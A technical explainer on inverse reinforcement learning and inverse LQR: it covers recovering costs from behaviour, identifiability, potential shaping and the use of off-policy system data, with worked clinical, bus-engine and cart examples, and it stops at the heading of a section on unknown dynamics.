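# Model-free inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a cost function from observed behaviour and off-policy data

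## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, which reward or cost the agent is acting on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it.

In a typical case, doctors in an intensive care unit must repeatedly decide how much sedative to give a patient on a mechanical ventilator and whether the patient can breathe unaided. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean having to put it back, while waiting too long exposes the patient to harm from the ventilator. The unit's records contain the vital signs and the decisions, but not how the doctors weighed these risks against each other. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and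 sedative dosing*, set out to infer those weights from past records. According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026), the hidden reward in this kind of clinical work is typically a set of weights on factors such as oxygenation, physiological stability and time on the ventilator.

Inferring the doctors' aims from their choices requires an assumption, called a behavioural model, about how those aims led to the choices. Without one, any record of choices is compatible with any aim. Yu and colleagues assumed that the recorded treatment was optimal, but the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* objects that it may not have been. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, even if it is not especially good at the task.

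### Why the reward and not just the policy?

A rule fitted from patient states to treatments is enough if the goal is only to treat patients as these doctors do. But such a rule mixes what the doctors want with how patients respond to the available treatments, so it goes out of date when those responses change. It also doesn't cover a new treatment, such as a sedative that wears off in half the time. With a reward function and data on the new drug, one can predict how the doctors would use it.

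Economists call this the Lucas critique. People change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to old decisions is a poor guide to a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this critique to explain why finding a reward that fits the behaviour is often not enough, and why one may need the agent's actual reward.

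In the best-known worked case, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which buses should get a rebuilt engine. From ten years of mileage and replacement records on 104 buses, Rust inferred the costs that Zurcher attached to running an ageing engine, including passenger goodwill lost in breakdowns, which Rust could not observe directly. Rust then computed how many engines Zurcher would buy at prices he had never faced. A regression of purchases on prices could not have done this, because engine prices had hardly changed.

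The inferred costs could still have been wrong. Rust also fitted a model in which Zurcher ignored the future entirely. The two models' predictions agreed at the actual parts price of $4,343 but differed at higher and lower prices, where there were hardly any purchases to check them against. So the prediction for a changed environment, which is the reason for recovering the reward, depends heavily on the behavioural model.

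### States, actions and values

Most of the field works with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The transition probabilities $T$ are called the dynamics of the environment, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. In the intensive care case, the state might hold the vital signs and the current dose, and the action would be the next dose and whether to keep or remove the tube.

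A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Two functions then measure how well a policy does. The value function is the total discounted reward expected from a state onward,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right],$$

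and the Q-function is the same total when the agent first takes a given action and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q-value. If an expert follows such a policy and always chooses $a$ over $b$, we can infer that $a$ has at least as high a Q-value, but not the size of the difference. Recorded behaviour is also rarely this consistent. Rust's first model implied that Zurcher would always replace an engine above a fixed mileage, but in the data he replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300.

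The usual remedy is a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\exp Q(s,b)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{b}\exp Q(s,b).$$

If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who sees that frequency can run the formula backwards and recover the difference of 1. (Many papers divide the Q-values by a temperature, which controls how random the choices are; here it is 1.)

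Econometrics and machine learning offer different explanations for why an agent might behave like this. In econometrics, the agent optimises exactly but also responds to private influences on each option that the observer cannot see, modelled as random shocks from a Gumbel distribution. In machine learning, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, that is, for keeping its choices random, and $V$ includes that bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two explanations give the same Q-function and the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

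### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control engineers mostly study the inverse problem in a different setting, where states and actions are vectors and the mathematics is simple enough to solve exactly. The state $x$ might be a vehicle's deviation from its course and the input $u$ the steering. The linear-quadratic regulator assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost at each step:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad \text{cost}_k=x_k^\top Qx_k+u_k^\top Ru_k.$$

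The matrix $Q$ penalises deviation and $R$ penalises effort. (By an unlucky convention the cost matrix shares its letter with the Q-function.) There is normally no discounting. The lowest total cost achievable from $x$ is itself quadratic, $x^\top Px$, where $P$ solves the algebraic Riccati equation

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

This equation plays the part that the recursion for the value function plays above: the cost from now on equals this step's cost plus the cost from the next state, given the best choice of $u$. The optimal policy is $u=-Kx$, with feedback gain

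$$K=(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The forward problem is to compute $K$ from $(A,B,Q,R)$, and the inverse problem is to recover the cost from $K$. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fix $R$ as the identity matrix in *Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Online Off-Policy Data Collection*, so $Q$ is the only unknown in the cost.

When the matrices are single numbers, we can do all of this by hand. Let $A=B=R=1$ and $Q=\tfrac12$. The Riccati equation reduces to $P^2=\tfrac12(P+1)$, so $P=1$ and $K=\tfrac12$, which means the controller halves the deviation at every step. To recover $Q$ from $K=\tfrac12$, we compute $P=K/(1-K)=1$ and then $Q=P^2/(P+1)=\tfrac12$. This backward calculation is no harder than the forward one, but it uses the values of $A$ and $B$.

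### The two-loop method and its gradient

Outside such simple cases there is rarely a formula for the reward, and the standard approach is trial and error in two nested loops. The algorithm guesses a reward. An inner loop solves the forward problem for that guess, finding the policy an agent with that reward would follow. An outer loop compares this policy with the expert's behaviour and revises the guess. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm has this form. Its inner loop computes Zurcher's expected future value for a given set of costs, and its outer loop searches for the costs that make his actual decisions most probable. On an IBM PC, computing that probability once took about four minutes, including one minute for the inner loop.

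How should the outer loop revise its guess? For soft-optimal experts the answer is simple. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. In the hospital, one feature might count hours on the ventilator and another might count failed removals of the tube. The task is to find the weights $\theta$. From the soft-optimal formula,

$$\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s')]-V_\theta(s).$$

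Now add up these log-probabilities along the expert's path, discounting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and average over paths. The value terms cancel in pairs, since the $+\gamma^{t+1}V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ from one step meets a $-\gamma^{t+1}V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ from the next, and only the first survives:

$$L(\theta)=\theta^\top\mu_E-\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)],\qquad \mu_E=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

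The vector $\mu_E$ holds the expert's average discounted features. To differentiate the remaining term, note that $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the best total of reward and entropy that any policy can reach. At a maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect, so $V_\theta$ changes with $\theta$ only through the reward, at a rate equal to the average features of the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself. Hence

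$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mu_E-\mu_{\pi_\theta}.$$

The gradient is the expert's average features minus the learner's. Suppose the doctors' patients average 60 discounted hours on the ventilator and 0.05 failed removals, while the policy for the current weights would give 48 hours and 0.15 failures. The current penalty is then too high for ventilator time and too low for failures, so the update lowers the first and raises the second. The updates stop when the averages match. Because $L$ is concave in $\theta$, any local maximum the search reaches is also a global maximum.

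Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced this approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). The version above, which handles random dynamics properly, is called maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer described it as the most popular formulation in the field at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The two terms require different data. The learner can estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations, without knowing the dynamics. But $\mu_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over paths that the learner's current policy would produce, and nobody has recorded those paths. If the dynamics are known, the learner can calculate this average. If they aren't, the obvious approach is to run $\pi_\theta$ and collect new on-policy data each time $\theta$ changes. In an intensive care unit, that would mean treating patients according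 to an unfinished estimate of what doctors value. Li and colleagues raise the same difficulty for control systems, where the expert works independently and will not run trial policies on request. In such cases, the learner has to estimate the second term, or a substitute for it, from data that other policies produced.

### Two sources of data

The learner can use demonstrations, which record the expert's choices and so carry the information about what the expert wants. It can also use system data, which show how the world responds to actions taken by anyone, for any reason.

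The one-dimensional regulator shows why both matter. In the earlier system, with $A=B=1$, $Q=\tfrac12$ and $K=\tfrac12$, the state under the expert's control obeys $x_{k+1}=(A-BK)x_k=\tfrac12x_k$. Suppose a second system has $A=\tfrac34$, $B=\tfrac12$ and the same $R=1$, and its expert has $Q=\tfrac54$. The Riccati equation then gives $P=2$ and again $K=\tfrac12$, so the state also halves at each step, since $\tfrac34-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. The two experts leave identical records, although one penalises deviation two and a half times as much as the other. More demonstrations would not distinguish them, but a single observation without control would. From $x=1$ with no input, the next state is 1 in the first system and $\tfrac34$ in the second. This observation contains no information about the expert's goals, but it identifies the system and therefore which of the two costs the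 expert has.

Control theorists consider system data varied enough, or persistently exciting, if the matrix of recorded states and inputs, with one column per time step, has full row rank. This means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Demonstrations from an exact linear controller are never persistently exciting, because $u=-Kx$ makes the input rows combinations of the state rows. The algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore takes only the expert's gain from a finite set of demonstrations. It takes everything else from separate system data, which can come from a different task as long as they are persistently exciting.

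In a Markov decision process, the corresponding requirement is coverage, meaning that the dataset must contain the states and actions on which the inference depends. A soft-optimal expert helps because it takes every action some of the time. Cao and colleagues point out that if every state is reachable from every other, both the policy and the transition probabilities can be estimated by counting from a long enough record of one soft-optimal agent. The same log then provides both the expert data and the system data, as does Kang's standard dataset, which lists states, expert actions and next states. In practice, an action that the expert takes once in ten thousand visits barely appears in the log, so system data from elsewhere are still useful.

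System data can also mislead if the recorded state omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome. Another hospital's records can show how patients respond to sedatives, even if its doctors had different priorities. But if those doctors gave more sedative to patients who looked agitated, and nobody recorded the agitation, the sedative will seem to have caused the effects of the agitation.

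### Model-free, off-policy, offline, imitation

Papers often use these four terms close together, and they describe different things.

"Model-free" means that the learner starts without knowing $T$, or $A$ and $B$, but it may still estimate them. Li and colleagues call their method model-free, although one form of their optimisation problem contains an explicit least-squares estimate of $A$ and $B$.

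Data are off-policy if they come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, even if they were collected recently. Data are offline if the dataset is fixed. The Li algorithm is off-policy but not offline, because it updates its estimate with a new state and input at every time step. Offline data are off-policy for nearly every policy that an IRL algorithm evaluates. A method can also be offline without being model-free, if it uses stored demonstrations and a trusted simulator.

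Imitation learning seeks a policy that behaves like the expert. The simplest kind fits actions to states directly, without a reward. Other imitation methods use a reward as an intermediate step, which blurs the boundary with inverse reinforcement learning. The classic example is Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), whose algorithm searches over rewards to guarantee performance close to the expert's, but may never find the expert's true reward. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not credibly predict what drivers would do under a new toll. They also distinguish these methods from offline reinforcement learning, which takes a reward as given and looks for a good policy in stored data.

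### How the problem arose

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria could lead to a given optimal policy and solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the problem in the form that control theorists still use, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. For linear systems with one input and a quadratic cost, Kalman showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its return difference, a measure of how strongly the feedback acts on disturbances at each frequency, has absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. Some stable controllers are therefore not optimal for any such cost. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) notes that when the dynamics are known, semidefinite programming,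 a standard form of convex optimisation over matrices, can now recover a cost for an optimal linear policy.

Economists reached the problem separately in the 1970s while trying to infer utilities from choices, and Rust described the bus study in a footnote as solving the "inverse" of the usual maintenance problem. Machine learning researchers came to it last, when Russell (1998) raised it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of the three assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed paths. All three are subject to what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. They chose among these rewards with a heuristic, picking the one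 that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

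## How much does an optimal policy reveal about the reward behind it?

If we know the dynamics and the expert's policy exactly, more recordings of the same behaviour cannot resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable if other rewards would have produced the same policy. The set of such rewards depends on the behavioural model and is largest for an agent that always acts optimally.

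### An agent that always takes the best action

Take a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which do what their names suggest. The discount factor is 0.9. An expert in A always moves to B, and in B it always stays. Its value at B is $10\,r(B,\text{stay})$, and its value at A is $r(A,\text{move})+9\,r(B,\text{stay})$. The policy is optimal if no single deviation improves on these values, which gives two conditions:

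$$r(A,\text{stay})\le 0.1\,r(A,\text{move})+0.9\,r(B,\text{stay}),$$
$$r(B,\text{move})\le 1.9\,r(B,\text{stay})-0.9\,r(A,\text{move}).$$

The behaviour reveals only these two inequalities on four unknown numbers. A reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else satisfies them, and still does if we add a penalty of 5 for the move from A to B. A bonus of 5 for the move also works, provided that leaving B carries a penalty of at least 2.6. So we can't tell whether the agent enjoys the move or puts up with it to get later rewards.

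A constant reward satisfies both conditions with equality. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action also always works, since the expert then receives the maximum reward at every step. Replacing the 1 with an arbitrary positive number in each state doesn't always work, although Cao and colleagues suggest it does. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the expert stays put in both. If the reward for staying were 0.01 in A and 100 in B, it would be better to move from A to B.

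With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ such inequalities. Ng and Russell worked out this set of rewards in 2000 for the case where the reward depends only on the state. If the expert's action is strictly best in every state, we can change all $nk$ rewards slightly, in any direction, without changing the optimal policy. So the policy doesn't imply any equation between the rewards.

### One free number per state

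A soft-optimal agent reveals more, because the frequencies of its choices measure differences in Q-value. Write $\lambda$ for the temperature and $f$ for the reward. Solving the soft-optimal formula for the reward gives

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

We know the policy, so the only unknown on the right is the value function. Because the value function itself depends on the reward, one might hope that only the true $V$ is consistent with the equation. Cao and colleagues prove the opposite. Pick any function $v$ of the state and define

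$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

An agent with this reward has $v$ as its value function and $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy. The derivation above shows the converse, that every reward consistent with $\pi$ has this form.

The proof is short. Let $V$ be the true value function for the reward we just defined, and let $g=(V-v)/\lambda$ be the scaled gap between it and our choice. Substituting $f$ into the recursion for $V$ gives

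$$\exp g(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\exp\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')\,|\,s,a]\big).$$

The right-hand side is an average of terms, none of which exceeds $\exp(\gamma\max g)$. At the state where $g$ is largest, this means $\max g\le\gamma\max g$, and since $\gamma<1$, the maximum can't be positive. The same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest shows that the minimum can't be negative. So $g$ is zero everywhere and $V=v$. The formula for soft-optimal choice then gives $\pi$ as the policy.

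Counting gives the same answer. There are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in total. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value for each state. Only one of these degrees of freedom is harmless. Adding a constant $c$ to every $v(s)$ adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward, which affects no decision in a process that never ends. The count also assumes that we know $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. If we don't know $\lambda$, we also lose the scale of the reward, because doubling $\lambda$ and every reward gives the same policy.

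Setting $v=0$ gives the simplest member of the family, $f=\lambda\log\pi$. Every state is worth the same to an agent with this reward, so it chooses actions by their immediate reward alone. Every soft-optimal planner therefore behaves identically to some agent that ignores the future. Rust could still compare a forward-looking Zurcher with a short-sighted one because he restricted the costs to a few parameters. With a separate free cost for every state and action, both models would have fitted perfectly.

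Economists have long known about this gap. Kang names Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as the classical result on what can be identified in models of Rust's type. Those models and soft-optimal IRL are the same model, so the same count applies. To fill the gap, econometricians usually assume that one action, the anchor, has a known reward in every state, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers.

### Potential shaping

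Two rewards that fit the same policy, built from $v_1$ and $v_2$, differ by $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')|s,a]$, where $w=v_2-v_1$. Ng, Harada and Russell studied differences of this kind in 1999 under the name of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Upsilon(s')-\Upsilon(s)$ to the reward for each transition. The potential $\Upsilon$ can be any function of the state, and in the difference above it is $-w$. Along any path the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Upsilon(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so the optimal policy stays the same.

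Shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity in the reward when an agent always takes the best action, because the inequalities also allow many changes that aren't shaping, but it accounts for all of the ambiguity when the agent is soft-optimal and the environment is fixed.

These analyses also differ in what happens when the environment changes. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee holds in every environment, because the shaping term added to the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Cao and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state and action only. In a fixed environment this loses nothing, since we can average the shaping term over the next states. But the average uses the current transition probabilities, and if these change, the old average left in the reward is no longer a shaping term. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well,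 and report that this reveals structure that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture.

### One policy and three forecasts

Suppose the agent in the two-state world is soft-optimal with $\lambda=1$. It moves from A to B with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. We can set $v(A)=0$, because only the difference between the values matters, and choose $v(B)$ freely. For example, with $v(B)=10$ the reward for moving from A to B is $\log 0.8+0-0.9\times10=-9.22$. The table gives the rewards for three choices of $v(B)$.

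| $v(B)$ | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Chance of "move" at A if both actions lead back to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 50% |
| 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 | 0.05% |

All three rewards produce exactly the same policy, but they describe agents with very different preferences. With $v(B)=0$, the agent is rewarded for moving when in A and staying when in B. With $v(B)=1.54$, the reward doesn't depend on the action, but is higher in B than in A. With $v(B)=10$, leaving B earns the highest reward, and going there is heavily penalised. The agent still goes to B because it can then earn the reward for leaving, but it usually stays there because after leaving it would incur the penalty for returning.

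Now suppose that the way out of A closes, so that both actions there lead back to A. The future is then the same whichever action the agent takes, and only the immediate rewards count. The log-odds of choosing "move" are

$$f(A,\text{move})-f(A,\text{stay})=\log 4-0.9\,\big(v(B)-v(A)\big).$$

We can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by varying $v(B)$. So we can't infer anything about this choice in the new environment from the policy in the old one, even if we know that policy exactly.

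The extreme forecast in the last row comes from the reward's penalty of 9 on the action "move". If we had attached the penalty to arriving in B instead, it would have disappeared along with the arrivals, and every choice of $v(B)$ would have predicted 80 per cent. That agreement wouldn't be evidence for 80 per cent, because we could equally well have attached the remaining $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.2$ to the arrivals too, and the forecast would have been 50 per cent. In the old environment, choosing "move" in A and arriving in B always happened together, so we can't tell from any record of it which one the agent cared about.

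### Assumptions that narrow the family

The middle row of the table is the only one whose reward depends on the state alone. If we assume this from the outset, $f(s,a)$ must be the same for both actions in each state, so the observed frequencies give equations for $v$. In A the equation is $\log(0.8/0.2)=0.9\,(v(B)-v(A))$, so $v(B)-v(A)\approx 1.54$. The equation in B happens to be identical. If the agent had stayed in B only 70 per cent of the time, the two equations would have conflicted and no state-only reward would have fitted.

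Cao and colleagues show that if transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails if, for example, the agent alternates between two groups of states whatever it does. We could then add $c$ to every reward in one group and subtract $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other without changing the agent's choices.

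If the intensive care doctors had a state-only reward, a dose of sedative would matter to them only through its effect on the patient, with no separate penalty for giving it. That may be close to the truth for some drugs, but at best the treatment records can be consistent with this assumption, not prove it.

A finite horizon can also help identify the reward. Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, its reward for an action in a given state is the same at every step, and we know its final payoff. At the last step, no unknown future rewards affect its choices, so they reveal the differences between the actions' immediate rewards in each state. Its earlier choices then reveal how it compares the states. Cao and colleagues show that this determines the reward up to a constant under two conditions. One step before the horizon, the agent must be able to be in any of the states. The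 available action sequences must also vary the expected discounted time in each state in $n$ linearly independent ways.

In one example, the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. A horizon of seven steps is enough here because the loops have lengths two and three, which share no common factor. If the reward can vary from step to step, however, the finite horizon doesn't help, and the agent's values are as unconstrained as before. The method also needs more data. Because the policy now depends on the time left, we need many complete runs instead of one long recording.

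### Quadratic costs

The linear-quadratic regulator also always takes the best action, but its behaviour reveals much more about the cost because it gives equations instead of just inequalities. Its input can vary continuously, so the derivative of the total cost with respect to the input is zero at the optimum, and each entry of the feedback gain $K$ therefore gives an equation. The quadratic form also leaves far fewer unknowns, since $Q$ has $n(n+1)/2$ independent entries however many values the state can take.

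The optimal policy still doesn't determine the scale of the cost. If we multiply $Q$ and $R$ by the same positive number, the Riccati solution $P$ scales by the same factor and $K$ doesn't change. We can remove this freedom with a normalisation, such as fixing $R$. That was enough to recover $Q$ in the one-dimensional systems of the previous section, but it usually isn't when there are more state variables than inputs.

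Consider a cart with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$. At each step the velocity is added to the position, and the input is added to the velocity:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=1,\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We look for every $Q$ that makes this $K$ optimal. Let $p_{11}$, $p_{12}$ and $p_{22}$ be the entries of $P$. The formula for the gain, $(R+B^\top PB)K=B^\top PA$, becomes

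$$(1+p_{22})\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}p_{12}&p_{12}+p_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entries give $p_{12}=1$, and the first then give $p_{22}=3$. But $p_{11}$ doesn't appear, so the gain tells us nothing about it. Writing $p_{11}=1+t$ and solving the Riccati equation for $Q$, we get

$$Q=P-A^\top P(A-BK)=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-t\\-t&1-t\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $t=0$ this is $\text{diag}(0.25,\,1)$, which penalises position and velocity separately. For $t=0.2$ it is

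$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.2\\-0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both are exact solutions. If we require $Q$ to be positive semidefinite, so that no deviation has a negative cost, then $t$ can lie anywhere between about −0.64 and 0.39. The penalty on velocity can therefore range from about 0.61 to 1.64 without changing the behaviour.

This is potential shaping again. The term that $t$ adds to the cost of each step is

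$$-2t\,x_1x_2-t\,x_2^2=t\,\big[x_1^2-(x_1+x_2)^2\big],$$

and $x_1+x_2$ is the position at the next step. So the change charges $t$ times the squared position now and refunds $t$ times the squared position one step later. Over the whole run only $t$ times the initial squared position remains, and no input can affect that.

The same construction works for any symmetric matrix $S$ with $SB=0$, that is, for any quadratic potential that the current input can't change within one step. It replaces $Q$ by $Q+S-A^\top SA$. If $R$ is fixed and $A-BK$ is invertible, these are the only alternatives to $Q$. The formula for the gain can be written as $RK=B^\top P(A-BK)$, which determines $B^\top P$, so two solutions for $P$ can differ only by a symmetric $S$ with $B^\top S=0$. With $n$ state variables and $m$ independent inputs, such matrices have $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$ free entries. This gives one for the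 cart and ten for a system with six state variables and two inputs, where $Q$ has 21 independent entries.

For some changes to the dynamics, every cost in the family predicts the same new gain. If we add friction, so that the cart loses half its velocity at each step, the next position is still $x_1+x_2$, and the charges and refunds still cancel. The predictions differ once velocity moves the cart by a different amount. If it carries the cart twice as far per step, the difference is tiny: the cost with $t=0$ predicts a gain of $(0.211,\ 1.244)$ and the cost with $t=0.2$ predicts $(0.206,\ 1.242)$. If it carries the cart only a tenth as far, the two ends of the family predict $(0.33,\ 0.60)$ and $(0.27,\ 0.73)$. This spread is much smaller than in the two-state example, where the forecasts covered the whole range of probabilities.

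### When is a quadratic cost unique?

Much of the control literature does not try to find the expert's own cost. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, study systems with continuous noise and sudden random shocks. They call a cost equivalent to the expert's if it has the same optimal gain, and their algorithms look for any equivalent cost. They also give conditions under which the expert's cost splits into two costs that are both equivalent to it. This is possible because a gain that minimises each of two costs also minimises their sum. Splitting a cost into two scaled copies of itself always meets their conditions, so the result guarantees that $Q$ and $R$ together are not unique. Whether $Q$ remains ambiguous after we fix $R$ depends on the system, as the cart and the one-dimensional examples show.

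A finite horizon can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the cart's controller stops after a known number of steps and there is no charge for the cart's final position. Nothing then cancels the refund for that position, so the costs in the family no longer share an optimal policy. With two decisions left, the optimal gain is $(0,\ 0.5)$ for the cost with $t=0$ and $(-0.11,\ 0.33)$ for the cost with $t=0.2$, so an observer who sees the end of the run can tell the two costs apart.

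This works only if we know the terminal cost or can relate it to another quantity. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, prove that the cost is again ambiguous if the terminal cost $H$ is free and there are fewer inputs than state variables. In continuous time, $Q$ can change by $\tau(A^\top S+SA)$ and $H$ by $-\tau S$, for any number $\tau$ that leaves both matrices positive semidefinite. The total cost then changes by an amount that depends only on the initial state. If $Q$ is positive definite, a nonzero change of this kind is always possible.

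Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, take the dynamics as known and ask which of the three cost matrices the time-varying gain $K(t)$ determines:

- If we know $Q$ and the terminal cost, $R$ is unique exactly when the rows of $K(t)$ are linearly independent over the whole run. Otherwise there is some combination of inputs that the expert never uses, and we can't tell exactly how expensive it is.
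- If we know $R$ and the terminal cost, $Q$ is unique when the system is controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. The same holds for the terminal cost if we know $R$ and $Q$. An uncontrollable system can still have a unique answer, because the alternatives may not be positive semidefinite.
- If we know only $R$, both other matrices are unique when the system is controllable and a certain matrix built from $A$ and $B$ has full column rank.

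The last condition, on rank, can hold only if there are as many independent inputs as state variables. When there are fewer, the shaping construction of Yu, Ni and Jiang produces a second solution of the same equations. The condition therefore fails for the cart and most mechanical systems, where forces change velocities first and positions only later.

Yu, Ni and Jiang avoid the problem by assuming that the terminal cost is a known multiple of $Q$ and fixing the scale through the trace of $R$. The cost is then unique if every other normalised change to $Q$ and $R$ would violate the conditions for optimality at some moment of the run. If the true $Q$ is positive definite, this is also necessary. They measure the size of the smallest such violation. When it is close to zero, the cost is unique in theory, but small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimate.

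Their result doesn't require known dynamics because the expert's gain $K(t)$ changes as the end approaches. The two experts of the previous section could leave identical records in different systems because their gains were constant. In one dimension, the expert's state evolves according to $A-BK(t)$. If we plot this number against $K(t)$, the points lie on a line with intercept $A$ and slope $-B$. A changing gain gives several points, which determine the line, but a constant gain gives only one point, and infinitely many lines pass through it. With several inputs, the gain must vary in every input direction.

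We can check this by giving each of the two experts a final step and a terminal cost equal to its own $Q$. At the last decision, the first expert reduces its state to 0.67 of its previous value and the second to 0.57, whereas without a final step both halved it. So demonstrations can reveal the dynamics as well as the cost, if the expert's task has a final step and we know enough about its terminal cost.

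At each step, many controllers plan over a finite horizon of, say, ten steps, apply only the first input and then plan again. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, show that the observer then loses the advantage of a finite horizon, because they see only the first-step gain and never the gains planned for later steps. With a purely quadratic cost, this gain has $mn$ entries, so it can determine at most $mn$ unknown numbers. Adding linear terms to the cost, such as those from a nonzero preferred position, gives the policy a constant offset and raises the limit to $m(n+1)$.

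For a purely quadratic cost, a new observation adds nothing if its state is a linear combination of the states already seen. Two observations of the cart at linearly independent states determine its gain, so further observations leave the same family of costs. However, all costs that fit the observations predict the same action at any linear combination of the observed states, as long as the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same.

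Jin and colleagues also tested an inferred cost on shorter planning horizons. They simulated a system much like the cart, with a controller that planned ten steps ahead, and inferred $Q$ from eight of its decisions, recorded without noise. They then used $Q$ to predict the controller's first action at 1,000 new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead. The mean errors were 0.16 and 0.38, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a rule fitted directly from states to actions, which can't take the new horizon into account. An inferred cost can therefore be useful even if it isn't the true one. The inferred $Q$ wasn't the true one here, since $Q$ had three unknown entries and the gain only two, so the data could not determine $Q$ uniquely. The test covers one system and one of the many costs that fit the eight decisions, and the others would in general have given different predictions for the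 shorter horizons.

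## How can a quadratic cost be recovered when the dynamics are unknown and the data are off-policy?

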